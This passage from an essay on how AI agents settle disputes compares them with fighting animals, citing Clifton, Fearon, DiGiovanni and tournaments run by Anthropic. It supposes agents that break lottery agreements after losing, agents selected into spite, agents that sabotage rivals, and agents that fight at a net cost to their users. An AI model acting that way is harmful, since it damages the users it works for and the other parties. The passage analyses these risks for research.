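What an AI agent has left after losing a dispute depends on what its developers trained it to value. If it cares only about finishing its present task, losing leaves it with nothing, like a male fig wasp whose only chance to mate is inside one fig. Such an agent would still accept a lottery, since a chance of winning without a fight is better than the same chance with one. But if it lost the draw, it would have a strong reason to break the agreement. An agent that also values its user's other projects,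 or its user's relations with the rival's user, has something to protect by conceding.

Training could also produce agents that would rather fight than settle. Clifton gives the example of agents that developers select for beating their opponents. An agent can raise its relative score by harming a rival, even when this lowers its own score, so selection may favour spite. Evolutionary theorists have explained spite in animals in a similar way. Some agents might also prefer punishing a rival indefinitely to accepting anything less than the settlement they want.

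AI agents can therefore be better or worse placed than animals, depending on whether their developers give them reasons to accept a loss. In Anthropic's tournaments, the losing agents gave up their whole task, so they evidently behaved as though something besides the task mattered.

### Acting for someone else

A stag that misjudges a fight suffers the injury himself. Fearon notes that leaders who order a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he leaves this out of his analysis. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to make strategic decisions on behalf of people, so those people, rather than the agent, may suffer when it misjudges a dispute.

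Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100 to its user, and a fight would do 40 worth of damage to the user. The user's expected gain from the fight is 30 − 40 = −10, so the user would want the agent to withdraw. If the agent counts only half of the damage, it calculates 30 − 20 = 10 and fights. This could easily happen if the agent can measure its progress on the task but not the damage to its user's other work. Clifton adds that an AI learning from people might copy biases that make people quarrel more than they would want to on reflection.

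An agent can also concede too much, as the losers of Anthropic's tournaments may have done. And a concession may not last, because a user who is unhappy with the result can start a new agent with the same instructions and reopen the dispute. The reliability of a settlement between agents therefore depends on whether their users are willing to accept it.

On the other hand, users can settle a dispute in ways that animals can't. If they work for the same company, they can ask a manager to decide, and if they don't, they may be able to rely on a contract or go to court. A manager or judge can consider which option is better for everyone involved, while a lottery weighted by each agent's odds of winning favors the agent that would be better at sabotaging the other. Two departments that share a codebase have no reason to want their choice of programming language to depend on which agent is better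 at sabotage.
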